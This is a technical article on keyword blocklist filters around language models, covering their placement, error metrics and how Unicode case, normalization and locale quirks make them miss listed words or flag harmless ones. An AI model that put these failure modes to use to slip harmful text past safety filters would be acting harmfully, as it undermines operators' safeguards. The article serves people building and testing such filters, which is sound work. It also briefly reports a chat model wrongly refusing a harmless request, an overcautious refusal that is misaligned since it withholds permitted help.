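# Keyword-based safety filters for language models across languages and locales

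## What a keyword filter does and where language models use one

A keyword filter is a program that checks text against a stored list of words, phrases or patterns, called a blocklist, and acts when it finds a match. It may reject the text, cut it short, write a log entry or add one to a count. Companies that run language models (programs trained on large collections of text to write a reply to a prompt) place keyword filters around the model as one safety measure among several. Researchers use the same technique to sort training text and to count how often a model declines a request. The technique is very simple for plain English, but for other languages the result depends on how the program treats letters, accents and word breaks, and sometimes on a setting of the machine it runs on.

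### Filter, classifier and refusal

Two other mechanisms can look just like a keyword filter from the outside. One is the safety classifier, or guardrail model, which is trained to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. It computes a score using patterns learned from labelled examples rather than a list of words, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks. For example, Jev, the subject of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), returns a probability, which ordinary application code turns into a decision. The other mechanism is the language model's own refusal. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, so the model writes "I cannot help with that" as it would any other answer, without a separate program intervening.

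Users can't always tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the language model. In the experiments of *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a classifier screens each medical query, and if it labels the query unsafe, the system returns a standard refusal. This looks like the model's refusal, but the model never receives the query. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked a chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, how to kill the lights in a room. It declined on the ground that it should not encourage violent activities. A word list containing "kill" would have given the same result, but there was no list. The model itself associated the word with violence, and Wang and colleagues weakened that association by changing the model's internal activations. Fixing a wrong refusal therefore requires finding its source first, because editing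 a blocklist doesn't change a refusal that the model wrote.

Some systems combine a keyword filter, trained classifiers and prompts to the language model itself. The guard around PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, uses classifiers to detect harmful, erotic and aggressive text, and a fast keyword engine to block slurs, personal-data patterns and other banned expressions (*PLLuM*, 2025). When a classifier triggers, the guard can also prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse.

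### Four places for a word list

Keyword filters can check both prompts and responses. According to Microsoft's instructions for block lists in its Foundry service, a match in the prompt produces an error instead of an answer, and a match in the response cuts the answer off. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for public generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers to check user input with keywords, classification models and other means. For models that run on the user's own device, it requires a review of the output with technologies such as keyword libraries.

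The third place keyword filters are used is training data, and the same standard lists keywords among the methods for filtering it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter in detail. It was meant to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers to make the blocklist, and a program then checked every training document against it. In the two-stage version, documents with two or more listed terms went on to a small trained classifier. The rest, about 92% of the pretraining documents, passed without further review.

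Evaluations are the fourth place where keyword filters are used. A researcher sends a model hundreds of prompts and needs to know how many it refused, so a program searches the responses for typical refusal wording. The classifier in *SLDR* (2026) converts each response to lower case and checks whether it contains any of six phrases, while *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compares only the opening of the response with a longer list. An error here changes a published refusal rate but doesn't block anyone.

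"Refusal classifier" can mean either a program that reads a response and labels it as a refusal, or one that reads a prompt and predicts whether the model will refuse. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) built both for an early ChatGPT, calling the first a "refusal classifier" and the second a "prompt classifier". Predicting refusals from prompts was harder. Their best prompt classifier was right on 75.9% of questions, while their best refusal classifier was right on 96.5% of responses. Below, "refusal classifier" always means a program that reads responses. "Refusal detector" is a synonym that covers both phrase lists and trained models, as it does in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026).

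### From bytes to a verdict

Computers store text as bytes, which a filter has to turn into characters before it can compare anything. The number that the Unicode standard gives a character is called its code point. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* gives the range of code points as 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal. The usual notation is U+ followed by the number, so A is U+0041. The same code point can correspond to different bytes, depending on the encoding. MDN, a reference site for web developers, gives the example of the Cyrillic letter Ф in *Code point*. Its code point is U+0424, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes D0 A4 and UTF-16 as 04 24.

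Take a blocklist with one harmless entry, "café", and the message "Meet me at the CAFÉ, please." A careful filter goes through six steps.

1. **Decode the bytes.** In UTF-8 the letter É arrives as the two bytes C3 89, and the program reads them as U+00C9. Under an older Western European encoding the same two bytes would come out as two unrelated characters, and the match would fail at the outset.
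2. **Normalize.** Some software writes É as a plain E (U+0045) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). The two forms look the same on screen, and Unicode treats them as equivalent. Normalization converts both to one standard sequence, here U+00C9.
3. **Remove case differences.** Case folding, Unicode's conversion for comparison without regard to case, turns CAFÉ into café.
4. **Find word boundaries.** The program splits the text at spaces and punctuation, which frees the word from its comma. A filter that skips this step and searches for the bare letters would also flag the French word "décaféiné" (decaffeinated), which contains them.
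5. **Compare with the blocklist.** The string that remains after all the conversions is the matching key. It equals the entry, provided that the entry went through the same conversions.
6. **Act.** The program blocks the message, or logs or counts it.

Real filters often skip steps. The *SLDR* classifier, as described, lower-cases the text and searches for substrings, without normalization or word boundaries. One of its phrases is "it is not", so it counts a response containing "It is not raining" as a refusal.

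Decoding depends on the encoding of the text, whatever its language. Unicode's normalization rules are also the same for every language, though a developer has to choose between several standard forms. Case rules can depend on language, since Turkish pairs capital and small i differently from English. Word boundaries depend heavily on language, because Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words as English does. A plain comparison of code points is the same in every language, so the comparison depends on language only if the program uses collation, the rules for ordering strings and deciding whether two count as equal. The Unicode Consortium notes that collation is usually specific to a particular language.

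### Language, locale and region

Many programs that follow language rules get the language from the locale. *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, defines a locale as an identifier for a set of international preferences. Programs pass it to one another or take it from the operating environment. The identifier tr-TR, for instance, stands for Turkish in Turkey, and software uses it to select rules for sorting, dates, number formats and, in some programming languages, letter case. Even a correct locale can leave choices open. W3C gives the example of a German user who may want either dictionary or phone-book sort order.

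The locale describes how someone configured the software, and it may not match the language of the text. The law and the provider's own rules determine which region's policy applies, not the locale or the language. That policy specifies which words belong on the list and what should happen when the filter finds a match.

Suppose a company offers a public chat service in mainland China, its filter runs on a server with the locale tr-TR, and a user types a prompt in German. The filter should split words and handle their endings by German rules. But the server's default lower-case function may follow Turkish rules and turn a capital I into a dotless ı, which German does not have, so a listed German word containing an I would no longer match its entry when typed in capitals. The blocklist has to satisfy Chinese rules. The reference annex of the Chinese standard describes a keyword library of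 at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. The annex also calls for test questions in every language the service supports, but its clause on the keyword library doesn't specify any language. A provider could therefore build a large library in Chinese alone and compare the German prompt with a list that contains no German.

### Counting the errors

A filter can miss a harmful text (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive, or false alarm). Testing it on texts already labelled harmful or harmless gives four counts, which are used to calculate the usual measures: harmful texts flagged (true positives, TP), harmful texts missed (FN), harmless texts flagged (FP) and harmless texts passed (true negatives, TN).

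- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the filter catches.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the filter flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when both parts are high.

If 1,000 messages include 50 harmful ones and a filter flags 60 messages, 40 of them harmful, recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and precision is 40/60, or 0.67. The false-positive rate is 20/950, about 2.1%, and F1 is 0.73. If only 5 in 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate catches 4 of them and raises about 21 false alarms, so precision drops to 0.16 and most of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Precision and F1 are therefore hard to compare across test sets unless the sets have the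 same share of harmful text.

For a refusal detector the formulas stay the same, with refusals in the place of harmful items.

A single figure can also hide which kind of error a filter makes. The PLLuM guard has an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) of 0.94 on both neutral and adversarial prompts. But its errors are mostly false alarms on neutral prompts (precision 0.89, recall 0.95) and mostly misses on adversarial ones (precision 0.97, recall 0.92). A filter with a low false-positive rate can still miss harmful prompts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and recommends it as an add-on rather than a main defence.

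### Why word lists remain in use

The most obvious reason to use a keyword filter is speed. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a tool that hides private details, such as file names, in the transcripts of AI agents. Its fixed rules process a turn of text in a median of about 14 microseconds, and a long turn of 6 kilobytes in under 100. An optional small language model, added to catch what the rules miss, takes 742 milliseconds, about 50,000 times as long as the rules take on an ordinary turn. In a test of 30 file names, everything the rules flagged was private, but they missed six in ten of the private names (precision 1.00, recall 0.40, F1 0.571). Adding the model raised recall to 1.00 and F1 to 0.909, which implies a precision of about 0.83. The test was small and concerned private details rather than harmful content, but a short word list will easily produce the same pattern of high precision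 and poor coverage.

Trained guards add expense and delay. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), they need dedicated graphics processors, and earlier measurements found delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. A response filter's delay adds to the language model's, because the filter cannot finish before the model does. String lookups, by contrast, run on ordinary processors. Running a classifier over a training corpus was practical for O'Brien and colleagues partly because their blocklist had already cleared nine documents in ten. All the filtering together took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

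A keyword filter is also predictable. With the same list, software and settings, a given text always gets the same result. A new library version or a different locale can change that result even if the list doesn't change. A reviewer can also read a blocklist from top to bottom and see why a text matched, which nobody can do with the parameters of a trained model. Corrections are quick because a new term takes effect in about five minutes, according to Microsoft, whereas a classifier might need new training data.

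A keyword list matches words without regard to their meaning. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guardrails, examines a blocklist of sexual vocabulary that removes any text containing a listed term, whether it is advice from a clinic or pornography. O'Brien and colleagues measured something close to this effect in the last phase of their training data. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier as a second stage reduced the figure to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had flagged, even at a threshold the researchers had deliberately set to remove too much. At a more usual threshold of 0.5, the figure was only 2.02%. The classifier also makes mistakes, so these are not exact counts of false alarms, but they suggest that most of the flagged documents merely shared vocabulary with the dangerous ones.

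A keyword filter misses harmful text that contains no listed word. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* found 257,210 sentences that none of its filters flagged, and three trained guardrails each labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. More than two thirds of the unsafe labels from one guardrail, Llama Guard, concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was meant to detect. Another, MD-Judge, marked 2,948 of the sentences for toxicity or for how they represent people, which several of the filters do target. An unknown share of the guardrails' unsafe labels will be false alarms.

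## Upper and lower case across languages

People write the same word as kill, Kill or KILL, but a blocklist usually stores it once. In English, a filter can match all three by converting the 26 capitals to small letters. Case conversion is less regular in other languages. Besides the Turkish i, there is the German ß, which becomes two letters in capitals, and the Greek sigma, which has two small forms.

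### Case mapping and case folding

Apart from case folding, which serves only for comparison, Unicode provides case mapping, the conversion of text to upper or lower case. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, the chapter of the standard with the formal rules, defines both character by character. For a string X:

- toLowercase(X) replaces each character C with Lowercase_Mapping(C).
- toUppercase(X) replaces each character C with Uppercase_Mapping(C).
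- toCasefold(X) replaces each character C with Case_Folding(C).

Two strings X and Y match without regard to case if and only if toCasefold(X) = toCasefold(Y). For the most correct results, a program should also normalize the strings.

The Consortium publishes the individual mappings in data files with each version of the standard, currently 18.0.0. UnicodeData.txt contains the simple mappings, which turn one character into one other character regardless of language or position. SpecialCasing.txt adds the mappings that change the length of the text or depend on the neighbouring characters or the language. Each line in this second file gives a code point, its lower-case, title-case and upper-case forms, and sometimes a condition. For example, the Unicode Consortium's *SpecialCasing-6.2.0.txt* (2012) has a line for U+0049 (I) with the lower-case form U+0131 (ı) and the condition "tr Not_Before_Dot",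 which means that in Turkish I becomes ı unless a combining dot follows it.

Case folding has its own file, CaseFolding.txt. A parser for it on Hackage, the package archive of the Haskell programming language, distinguishes the four kinds of entry:

- **C (common)** entries apply to both simple and full folding, such as A to a.
- **F (full)** entries make the text longer, such as ß to ss.
- **S (simple)** entries give a single character where the full folding would give several. The capital ẞ (U+1E9E), for instance, folds to ß instead of ss.
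- **T (Turkic)** entries are optional alternatives for I and İ.

Full case folding uses the C and F entries, while simple case folding uses the C and S entries. The standard's definition of a caseless match uses full folding without the Turkic entries.

Case folding, often described as a thorough kind of lower-casing, converts Cherokee letters to capitals, because Unicode encoded the capitals first and had promised to keep existing foldings stable. A filter that folds each message but only lower-cases its blocklist would miss every Cherokee entry.

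### Dotted and dotless i

Turkish has two letters where English has one. The dotted letter is i in lower case and İ in upper case, and the dotless letter is ı in lower case and I in upper case. Unicode uses the same code points for i and I in both languages, so the character alone doesn't determine which pairing applies. The table shows how each language's rule converts the four characters.

| Character | Lower case, default | Lower case, Turkish | Upper case, default | Upper case, Turkish | Folding, default | Folding, Turkic |
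|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (U+0049) | i | ı | I | I | i | ı |
| i (U+0069) | i | i | I | İ | i | i |
| İ (U+0130) | i + U+0307 | i | İ | İ | i + U+0307 | i |
| ı (U+0131) | ı | ı | I | I | ı | ı |

U+0307 is a combining dot above. After a small i it is hard to see, because the letter already has a dot.

Suppose a blocklist contains "kill" and the filter converts text to lower case using Turkish rules. The message "KILL" becomes "kıll", which differs from the entry by one code point, so the filter misses it. The filter still catches "kill" and "Kill", where the i is already lower case. If the entry is stored as "KILL" and converted with the same function, it also becomes "kıll", so the filter catches "KILL" but misses "kill". Comparing in upper case under Turkish rules fails too, because "kill" becomes "KİLL" and "KILL" stays as it is.

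This error would matter more in a refusal detector than in a filter on users' messages, because few people write whole messages in capitals but many English refusals begin with a capital "I". Lowercasing "I cannot help with that" under Turkish rules gives "ı cannot help with that", so a search for "i cannot" finds nothing. An evaluation run on a machine that uses these rules would undercount refusals.

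The reverse error comes from applying English lowercasing rules to Turkish text. The Turkish word *sıkı* ("tight") is written SIKI in capitals. English rules convert this to *siki*, a form of a vulgar word for the penis, while Turkish rules would convert it back to *sıkı*. A filter with the vulgar word on its list then flags a harmless message.

In *Case conversion int StringTools ignores the locale*, Arysin, a contributor to the proofreading program LanguageTool, lists Tatar, Kazakh, Azerbaijani and Crimean Tatar as affected along with Turkish (the rule concerns their Latin spelling). The software had no locale for Crimean Tatar, so Arysin used the made-up combination tr_UA, Turkish in Ukraine, to get the right letters. The parts of the program that ignored the locale still suggested a spelling with a plain I for *İngliz*. SpecialCasing.txt has language-specific lines for i only for Turkish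 and Azerbaijani, so a filter that correctly identifies a text as Crimean Tatar may still apply the default rules.

### Comparing in upper case or in lower case

Upper and lower case work equally well for comparison in English, but in other languages they can give different matches because several lowercase letters may share a capital. Under the default rules, upper-casing turns both i and ı into I, while lower-casing leaves them unchanged. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* state that no casing operation is reversible. The three pairs below show the effect on a comparison.

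| Pair | Compared in lower case | Compared in upper case | Compared after full folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| sıkı / siki | different | same | different |
| heiß / heiss | different | same | same |
| όσος / όσοσ | different | same | same |

Comparing in upper case therefore produces more matches, some of them wrong. A filter that does this flags *sıkı* even when the user typed it in lower case. Java's equalsIgnoreCase method has a similar effect because it converts each character to upper case and then to lower case before comparing.

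Case folding keeps *sıkı* and *siki* distinct only because of an exception. To build the folding table, the Unicode Consortium groups characters that any case mapping connects, then chooses one character to represent each group. This would group i, I and ı together, because I is the capital of both i and ı. The Consortium instead set the foldings of ı and İ by hand to get the best matches by default.

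The alternative Turkic foldings can also stop equivalent spellings from matching. Unicode treats İ as equivalent to I followed by a combining dot, but these foldings turn the single character into i and the two-character sequence into ı followed by a dot. The Turkish lower-case rules avoid this by checking for the dot, but folding ignores context.

### German ß, Greek sigma and missing accents

The German letter ß is usually capitalized as SS, so the swear word *Scheiße* is usually written SCHEISSE in capitals, which lower-cases to *scheisse*. A blocklist that contains only the ordinary spelling, *scheiße*, misses it. In Python, lower() leaves ß unchanged, upper() returns SS, and casefold() returns ss, according to a comment in the code of a Unicode library (Flynn, 2023). If the filter case-folds both the message and the list, both spellings become *scheisse* and match. This also covers Swiss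 German, which always uses ss instead of ß.

Folding ß to *ss* merges words that differ only in this spelling. *Buße* (penance) and *Busse* (buses) become the same string, as do *Maße* (measurements) and *Masse* (mass). For most blocklists the benefit outweighs this drawback, because few entries fold to the same string as a harmless word. A developer can find those few by folding a German dictionary and checking for other words that match an entry.

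Greek writes sigma as ς at the end of a word and as σ elsewhere, but has only one capital, Σ. The full lower-casing rules turn Σ into ς if a letter with case precedes it and none follows, ignoring certain marks in between, so ΌΣΟΣ becomes όσος. A function that converts each character on its own produces όσοσ, which does not match the blocklist entry όσος. The full rules can also cause a mismatch when a blocklist entry is only the beginning of a word. Lower-casing a capitalized stem that ends in Σ gives it a final ς, but the same letter in the middle of a longer word becomes σ. Case folding turns every sigma into σ and removes both problems.

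Case folding and lower-casing don't restore accents that the writer left out. Microsoft's *Case mapping* notes that French usage may omit accents on capitals, although the Académie française specifies them. CAFE becomes "cafe", which doesn't match the entry "café". Greek writers also commonly drop accents in capitals. The Unicode Consortium treats this removal as an adaptation for Greek, outside the default rules. Under the default rules, ΟΣΟΣ becomes οσος, which differs from όσος. A filter for Greek or French needs either unaccented copies of its entries or a separate step that removes accents, at the risk of merging words that differ only in an accent.

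A much rarer failure affects Lithuanian dictionaries, where an i keeps its dot under an accent. The text encodes this dot as a separate combining character, which case folding leaves in place, so the match fails unless the program removes the dot first.

### Changes in length and position

Several of these conversions change the number of characters. According to the Unicode Consortium, one character can become at most three, as when the Greek letter ΐ is capitalized. The number of bytes can change independently of the number of characters. In UTF-8, *topkapı* takes eight bytes and TOPKAPI seven, though both have seven characters. *Heiß* has four characters and HEISS five, but both take five bytes.

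This matters when a filter searches a converted copy but masks the word in the original. For example, the harmless message "DİKKAT: café" (*dikkat* means "attention") contains the listed word "café", which starts at position 8, counting from zero. Lower-casing by the default rules turns İ into two code points, which moves the word to position 9 in the converted copy. If the program masks four characters of the original from position 9, it leaves the c visible and runs one place past the end of the message. Each additional İ before the word shifts the mask by another place. Keeping the original text beside the folded copy, as the Consortium recommends, preserves the message, but to mask the right characters the program also needs a record of which original character each converted one came from.

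The extra code point can also break a plain search. In *Turkish Capital [İ] Error in mb_strtolower();* (2019), a bug report for the programming language PHP, a user lower-cased a title containing "Sİezon" and searched it for "siezon". The search worked in PHP 7.2 but failed in 7.3, where mb_strtolower began to return i with a combining dot. The maintainers closed the report as "Not a bug" because the new result follows Unicode. One of them later pointed to an option that ignores SpecialCasing.txt. A filter built on this function could have lost matches after a routine PHP upgrade, even if its blocklist stayed the same.

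Two functions in the same library can also lower-case the same letter differently. A user named monarchdodra (2014) reported that a function in the D programming language for lower-casing a single character left İ unchanged. The full lower-case form has two code points, and the function could return only one. The developers changed it to return a plain i and left the function for whole strings returning i followed by a combining dot. Both results follow Unicode, the first by its simple mapping and the second by its full mapping. A filter that prepares its list with one function and its messages with the other will miss matches even if every machine has the same settings.

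### How programming languages choose the rules

In some programming languages, the usual lower-case function follows the machine's locale unless the programmer specifies otherwise.

| Language | Usual function | Source of the case rules | Alternative that ignores the machine's locale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | toLowerCase() | default locale of the running program | toLowerCase(Locale.ROOT) |
| .NET | ToLower() | current culture, .NET's term for a locale | ToLowerInvariant() |
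| C | tolower(), towlower() | the program's current locale | a fixed conversion table |
| PHP | strtolower() | current locale up to version 8.1, fixed English letters from 8.2 | mb_strtolower() |
| Python | lower() | Unicode's default rules | lower() itself, or casefold() for comparison |

Java normally takes its default locale from the operating system when the program starts, so the same filter can behave differently on a developer's laptop and on a server. A C program starts in a neutral locale and adopts the machine's setting only if its code calls `setlocale` to do so, so the filter's behavior may depend on a call elsewhere in the program.

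In older versions of PHP, lowercasing could also leave a capital I unchanged. *strtolower/upper should be locale unaware for Turkish I* (2014) reported this for strtolower() under a Turkish locale with UTF-8. KILL would have become "kIll", which matches neither the English nor the Turkish form. The letter probably stayed unchanged because the function worked on single bytes, while ı takes two bytes in UTF-8. A maintainer replied that the function was following the locale as intended, and advised against using locale-dependent functions. Since PHP 8.2, strtolower() has not depended on the locale, but it converts only the letters A to Z. CAFÉ becomes "cafÉ" and doesn't match the filter entry "café", so a filter for any language with accented letters needs mb_strtolower().

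### PostgreSQL and Spring

Locale settings have long caused errors in ordinary software. In May 2004, Ismail Kizir reported a Turkish locale bug in the database system PostgreSQL, whose parser has to recognize command words, some of which, such as INSERT, contain an I. He suggested, "Don't use a locale-dependent lowercase function in the keyword parsing process." Gunduz (2004), in *Re: Turkish locale bug*, replied that the developers had already discussed the matter and that a fault in the C library's Turkish locale might be another cause.

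Twenty years later, a similar error weakened a blocklist in Spring, a framework for building web applications in Java. Spring's DataBinder component copies values from a web request into the fields of a Java object. A request may name fields that were not on the web page, such as an internal account number, so developers can give DataBinder a list called disallowedFields, with patterns for the names of fields it must not fill.

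At first the comparison was case-sensitive, so a name with different capitalization could get past its entry. This vulnerability was CVE-2022-22968 (a CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed security flaw). Spring's developers fixed it by making the patterns case-insensitive with Java's toLowerCase(). Spring's *CVE-2024-38820*, an advisory of 17 October 2024, explains that this function has locale-dependent exceptions, which could leave fields unprotected. On a machine set to Turkish, for example, the name "ID" would become "ıd" and no longer match a pattern "id". Marek Parfianowicz, an engineer at the software company Atlassian, had reported the problem, which affected versions 5.3.0 to 5.3.40, 6.0.0 to 6.0.24, 6.1.0 to 6.1.13 and older unsupported versions. Spring rated its severity as low and released corrected versions.

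The repair of the first flaw introduced the second because it made the comparison case-insensitive without specifying which locale's case rules to use. The repaired code would have passed any test on a machine with English settings, but a test under a Turkish locale could have exposed the flaw. When a blocklist fails to match, the forbidden item goes through without an error. The same mistake in a list of permitted fields would cause the program to reject a legitimate field, and a user would probably complain.

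Spring's flaw is weaker evidence about language models because DataBinder checks field names, not messages. The advisory gives no count of affected applications and mentions no attack, so we can't infer from it how often filters around language models fail this way. Field names are also easier to check than messages. Programmers mostly write them in unaccented Latin letters, so one fixed rule for every machine is enough. Messages can be in any language, and a rule that suits one language can be wrong for another.

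### Python and the language of the text

Much of the software around language models is written in Python, whose lower() ignores the machine's locale setting. It turns KILL into "kill" and "I cannot" into "i cannot" on a server in Istanbul just as it does in London. An evaluation script that uses lower() won't report a different refusal rate because someone changed the locale. A Turkish locale setting therefore causes no lowercasing errors if the whole filter runs in Python, but a product may still pass the text through a Java service or a database with its own rules.

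Errors caused by the language of the text remain, and in Python they are the same everywhere. Consider a Turkish blocklist with *saldırı* (attack) and *silah* (weapon). In correct Turkish capitals, these are SALDIRI and SİLAH. Python's lower() turns SALDIRI into "saldiri", with i in place of ı, and SİLAH into "silah" with an extra combining dot after the i, so neither matches its entry. The filter will miss every listed word containing ı or i when the word is written in correct Turkish capitals. casefold() doesn't help, since the default foldings give the same results here. The false alarm for SIKI also remains.

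A filter can apply Turkish rules to Turkish text only if it knows which text is Turkish. The Unicode Consortium warns that language information is often missing when a program compares strings. For environments such as file systems, where text has no language label, it says that programs must not use language-specific mappings. A program might otherwise build an index under one set of rules and search it under another. Chat messages often have no language label either, and a Turkish message may contain an English word.

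A filter can avoid choosing between the default and Turkish rules by making a lower-case copy of each message under each set of rules and flagging the message if either copy matches. The blocklist stays in its ordinary lower-case spelling. The default copy then catches KILL, and the Turkish copy catches SALDIRI and SİLAH. This reduces the misses and adds only a second lookup, which takes very little time. It doesn't remove the false alarm for *sıkı*, because the default copy of SIKI still contains the vulgar word. For that, the filter has to identify the message as Turkish, which is hard to do from a single word in capitals.

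## Different encodings of the same visible text

Two words with the same letters in the same case can still fail to match, because Unicode often has more than one way to encode a letter. The keyboard layout or other software usually determines which encoding a writer produces. In the text of 983,004 scanned Harvard library volumes prepared for *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), the letter é could be one code point or two, depending on how the text-recognition software was set up. Related problems affect word counts. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives a short sentence with emoji and look-alike letters in which a reader counts eight words. One text-analysis program counted nine, and two others counted 13.

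### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the standard, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters or sequences, such as the two encodings of é, or the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9), should always look and behave the same when displayed correctly. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and connects characters that have the same basic identity but may look different, such as ² and 2, or the single character ﬁ and the letters f and i.

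A program tests whether two strings are equivalent by converting both to the same normalization form and comparing the results. In the names of the four forms, D stands for decomposed, C for composed and K for compatibility. The table shows "ﬁancé", typed with the single character ﬁ (U+FB01), in each form.

| Form | What the program does | Result, character by character | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|
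| NFD | canonical decomposition | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, U+0301 | 6 |
| NFC | canonical decomposition, then composition | ﬁ, a, n, c, é | 5 |
| NFKD | compatibility decomposition | f, i, a, n, c, e, U+0301 | 7 |
| NFKC | compatibility decomposition, then canonical composition | f, i, a, n, c, é | 6 |

The Vietnamese word *Việt* shows the steps in more detail, because its third letter has two marks. Here are three canonically equivalent encodings:

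- **Composed:** U+0056 (V), U+0069 (i), U+1EC7 (ệ), U+0074 (t)
- **Partly composed:** U+0056 (V), U+0069 (i), U+00EA (ê), U+0323 (dot below), U+0074 (t)
- **Decomposed:** U+0056 (V), U+0069 (i), U+0065 (e), U+0323 (dot below), U+0302 (circumflex), U+0074 (t)

To convert the partly composed version to NFC, a program first splits ê into e and a circumflex. It then sorts the marks by a number that Unicode assigns to each, which puts the dot below before the circumflex. The result is the decomposed version, which is the NFD form. To reach NFC, the program then combines e with the dot below into ẹ (U+1EB9), and ẹ with the circumflex into ệ (U+1EC7).

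The Unicode Consortium says that programs should always compare canonically equivalent strings as equal. A filter can do this with either NFC or NFD, but NFC is safer if the filter searches for bare substrings. In NFD, the Spanish word *papá* (dad) ends in a plain a followed by a combining accent, so a search for *papa* (potato) finds it. In NFC, the last letter is a different code point, so the search correctly finds no match.

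The filter also has to normalize the blocklist, even if someone typed every entry with single code points, because NFC decomposes a few letters. The Hindi letter क़ (U+0958), for example, becomes two code points in every normalization form, so an entry stored with U+0958 would never match a normalized message.

The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not normalized. This affects filters that check responses arriving in pieces. If one piece ends in "cafe" and the next begins with a combining accent, normalizing each piece separately leaves the word decomposed, so it won't match the entry "café". The filter should normalize again across the join.

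### Ordinary spelling differences

Many differences between spellings fall outside canonical equivalence, and NFKC resolves only some of them.

| Difference | One spelling | Another spelling | Does NFKC make them equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Persian kaf | كتاب (book) | کتاب | no |
| Arabic and Persian yeh | ايران (Iran) | ایران | no |
| Arabic vowel marks | كِتَاب (book) | كتاب | no |
| Persian zero-width non-joiner | می‌روم (I go) | میروم | no |
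| Half-width katakana | ｶﾞｲﾄﾞ (guide) | ガイド | yes |
| Korean jamo | 한 as three code points | 한 as one code point | yes, as does NFC |
| Uzbek apostrophes | oʻzbek (Uzbek) | o'zbek | no |
| Traditional and simplified Chinese | 學校 (school) | 学校 | no |

**Kaf and yeh.** Arabic and Persian share the word for "book", but an Arabic keyboard produces kaf as U+0643 and a Persian one as U+06A9. Yeh is U+064A in Arabic and U+06CC in Persian, and the two look identical in the middle of a word. A Persian blocklist therefore won't match words with these letters when someone types them on an Arabic keyboard. Unicode treats these as separate letters, so the filter needs its own rule to convert each pair to one letter. Some writers leave the dots off a final yeh, which makes it look like another letter, alef maksura (U+0649). The rule shouldn't merge that letter with yeh, because doing so would also merge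 على ("on") with the name علي (Ali).

Most Arabic text omits the short vowels, but religious texts and schoolbooks often print them as marks above and below the letters. NFKC keeps these marks, but a filter can delete the common ones, U+064B to U+0652, from both the message and the blocklist. Deleting every combining mark after decomposition would also remove the hamza from أ, leaving a plain alef.

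The **zero-width non-joiner** (U+200C) is an invisible character that stops two neighbouring letters from joining. Persian spelling uses it inside many words, but writers often omit it or type a space instead. Removing the character makes the spellings with and without it identical, but the spelling with a space still differs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives two Persian words that differ only in this character: نامه‌ای, with the non-joiner, means "a letter", and نامهای, without it, means "names of".

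**Half-width katakana.** Older Japanese systems stored katakana, a Japanese syllabic script, in a narrow form, with the mark for a voiced consonant as a separate character. NFC does not change these characters, but NFKC converts them to ordinary katakana and combines each mark with the character before it.

**Korean jamo.** Korean combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. The syllable 한 can be one code point (U+D55C) or three jamo (U+1112, U+1161 and U+11AB). Unicode converts between the two forms using the formula AC00 + (L × 21 + V) × 28 + T, where AC00 is hexadecimal and L, V and T are the numbers of the initial consonant, vowel and final consonant. For 한 these are 18, 0 and 4, so the code point is AC00 plus 10,588 (295C in hexadecimal), which is D55C. Unicode also has separate code points for jamo that stand alone, as in ㅋㅋ, which represents laughter in chat. NFKC converts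 these to ordinary jamo but doesn't reliably assemble them into the intended syllables.

The Uzbek Latin alphabet has the letters oʻ and gʻ, properly written with U+02BB. People also type a straight apostrophe, either curly single quotation mark or a backtick instead, and NFKC changes none of these characters. Zhang (2026), in *Universal or Language-Family-Specific Script Unification for Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, prepared Wikipedia text in Uzbek and ten other Turkic languages by applying NFC and then converting apostrophe-like characters to the straight apostrophe. A filter needs a similar rule. In English, the same rule makes "can't" match whether it is typed with a straight or a curly apostrophe, which affects refusal counts.

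**Chinese scripts.** Mainland China uses simplified characters, and Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Unicode encodes most of the differing characters separately, so a filter needs a conversion table or two sets of entries. Converting to simplified characters is easier than the reverse because several traditional characters can share one simplified form. For example, 發 (to send out) and 髮 (hair) both become 发, so a program converting 发 to traditional has to choose between them from context. A character table also can't cover differences in vocabulary. "Software" is 软件 in mainland China and 軟體 in Taiwan, and converting the Taiwanese word character by character gives 软体, which doesn't match 软件.

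### NFKC_Casefold and the matching key

NFKC doesn't change capitals, and case folding doesn't convert half-width letters, so a filter that should ignore both differences has to apply both, and it has to normalize after folding. For example, Å can be one code point (U+00C5) or A followed by a combining ring. Folding turns the first into the single code point å and the second into a lowercase a followed by a combining ring, which are still different strings until the filter normalizes them.

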